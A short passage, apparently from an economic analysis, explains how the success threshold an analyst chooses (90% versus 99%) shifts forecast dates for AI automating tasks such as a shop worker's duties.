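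A success rate also differs from the probability in the dated formula. If AI handles 90% of a shop's customer queries acceptably, one query in ten goes wrong, and the shop might not consider the task automated at all. To get a date, an analyst has to decide what success rate counts as feasible. The odds of success in this study grow by 40% to 50% a year, so going from 90% to 99%, which multiplies the odds by eleven, would take six or seven years. If a threshold of 90% put a task in 2030, a threshold of 99% would put it in 2036 or 2037.

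For the shop job, an analyst could use measured success rates for record-keeping and the written part of advising customers, and forecasts for shelf and fitting-room work. The forecasters would need to know what success rate the analyst requires before counting a measured task as feasible. Otherwise, a task that machines do well nine times out of ten might count as feasible in one part of the score but not the other.
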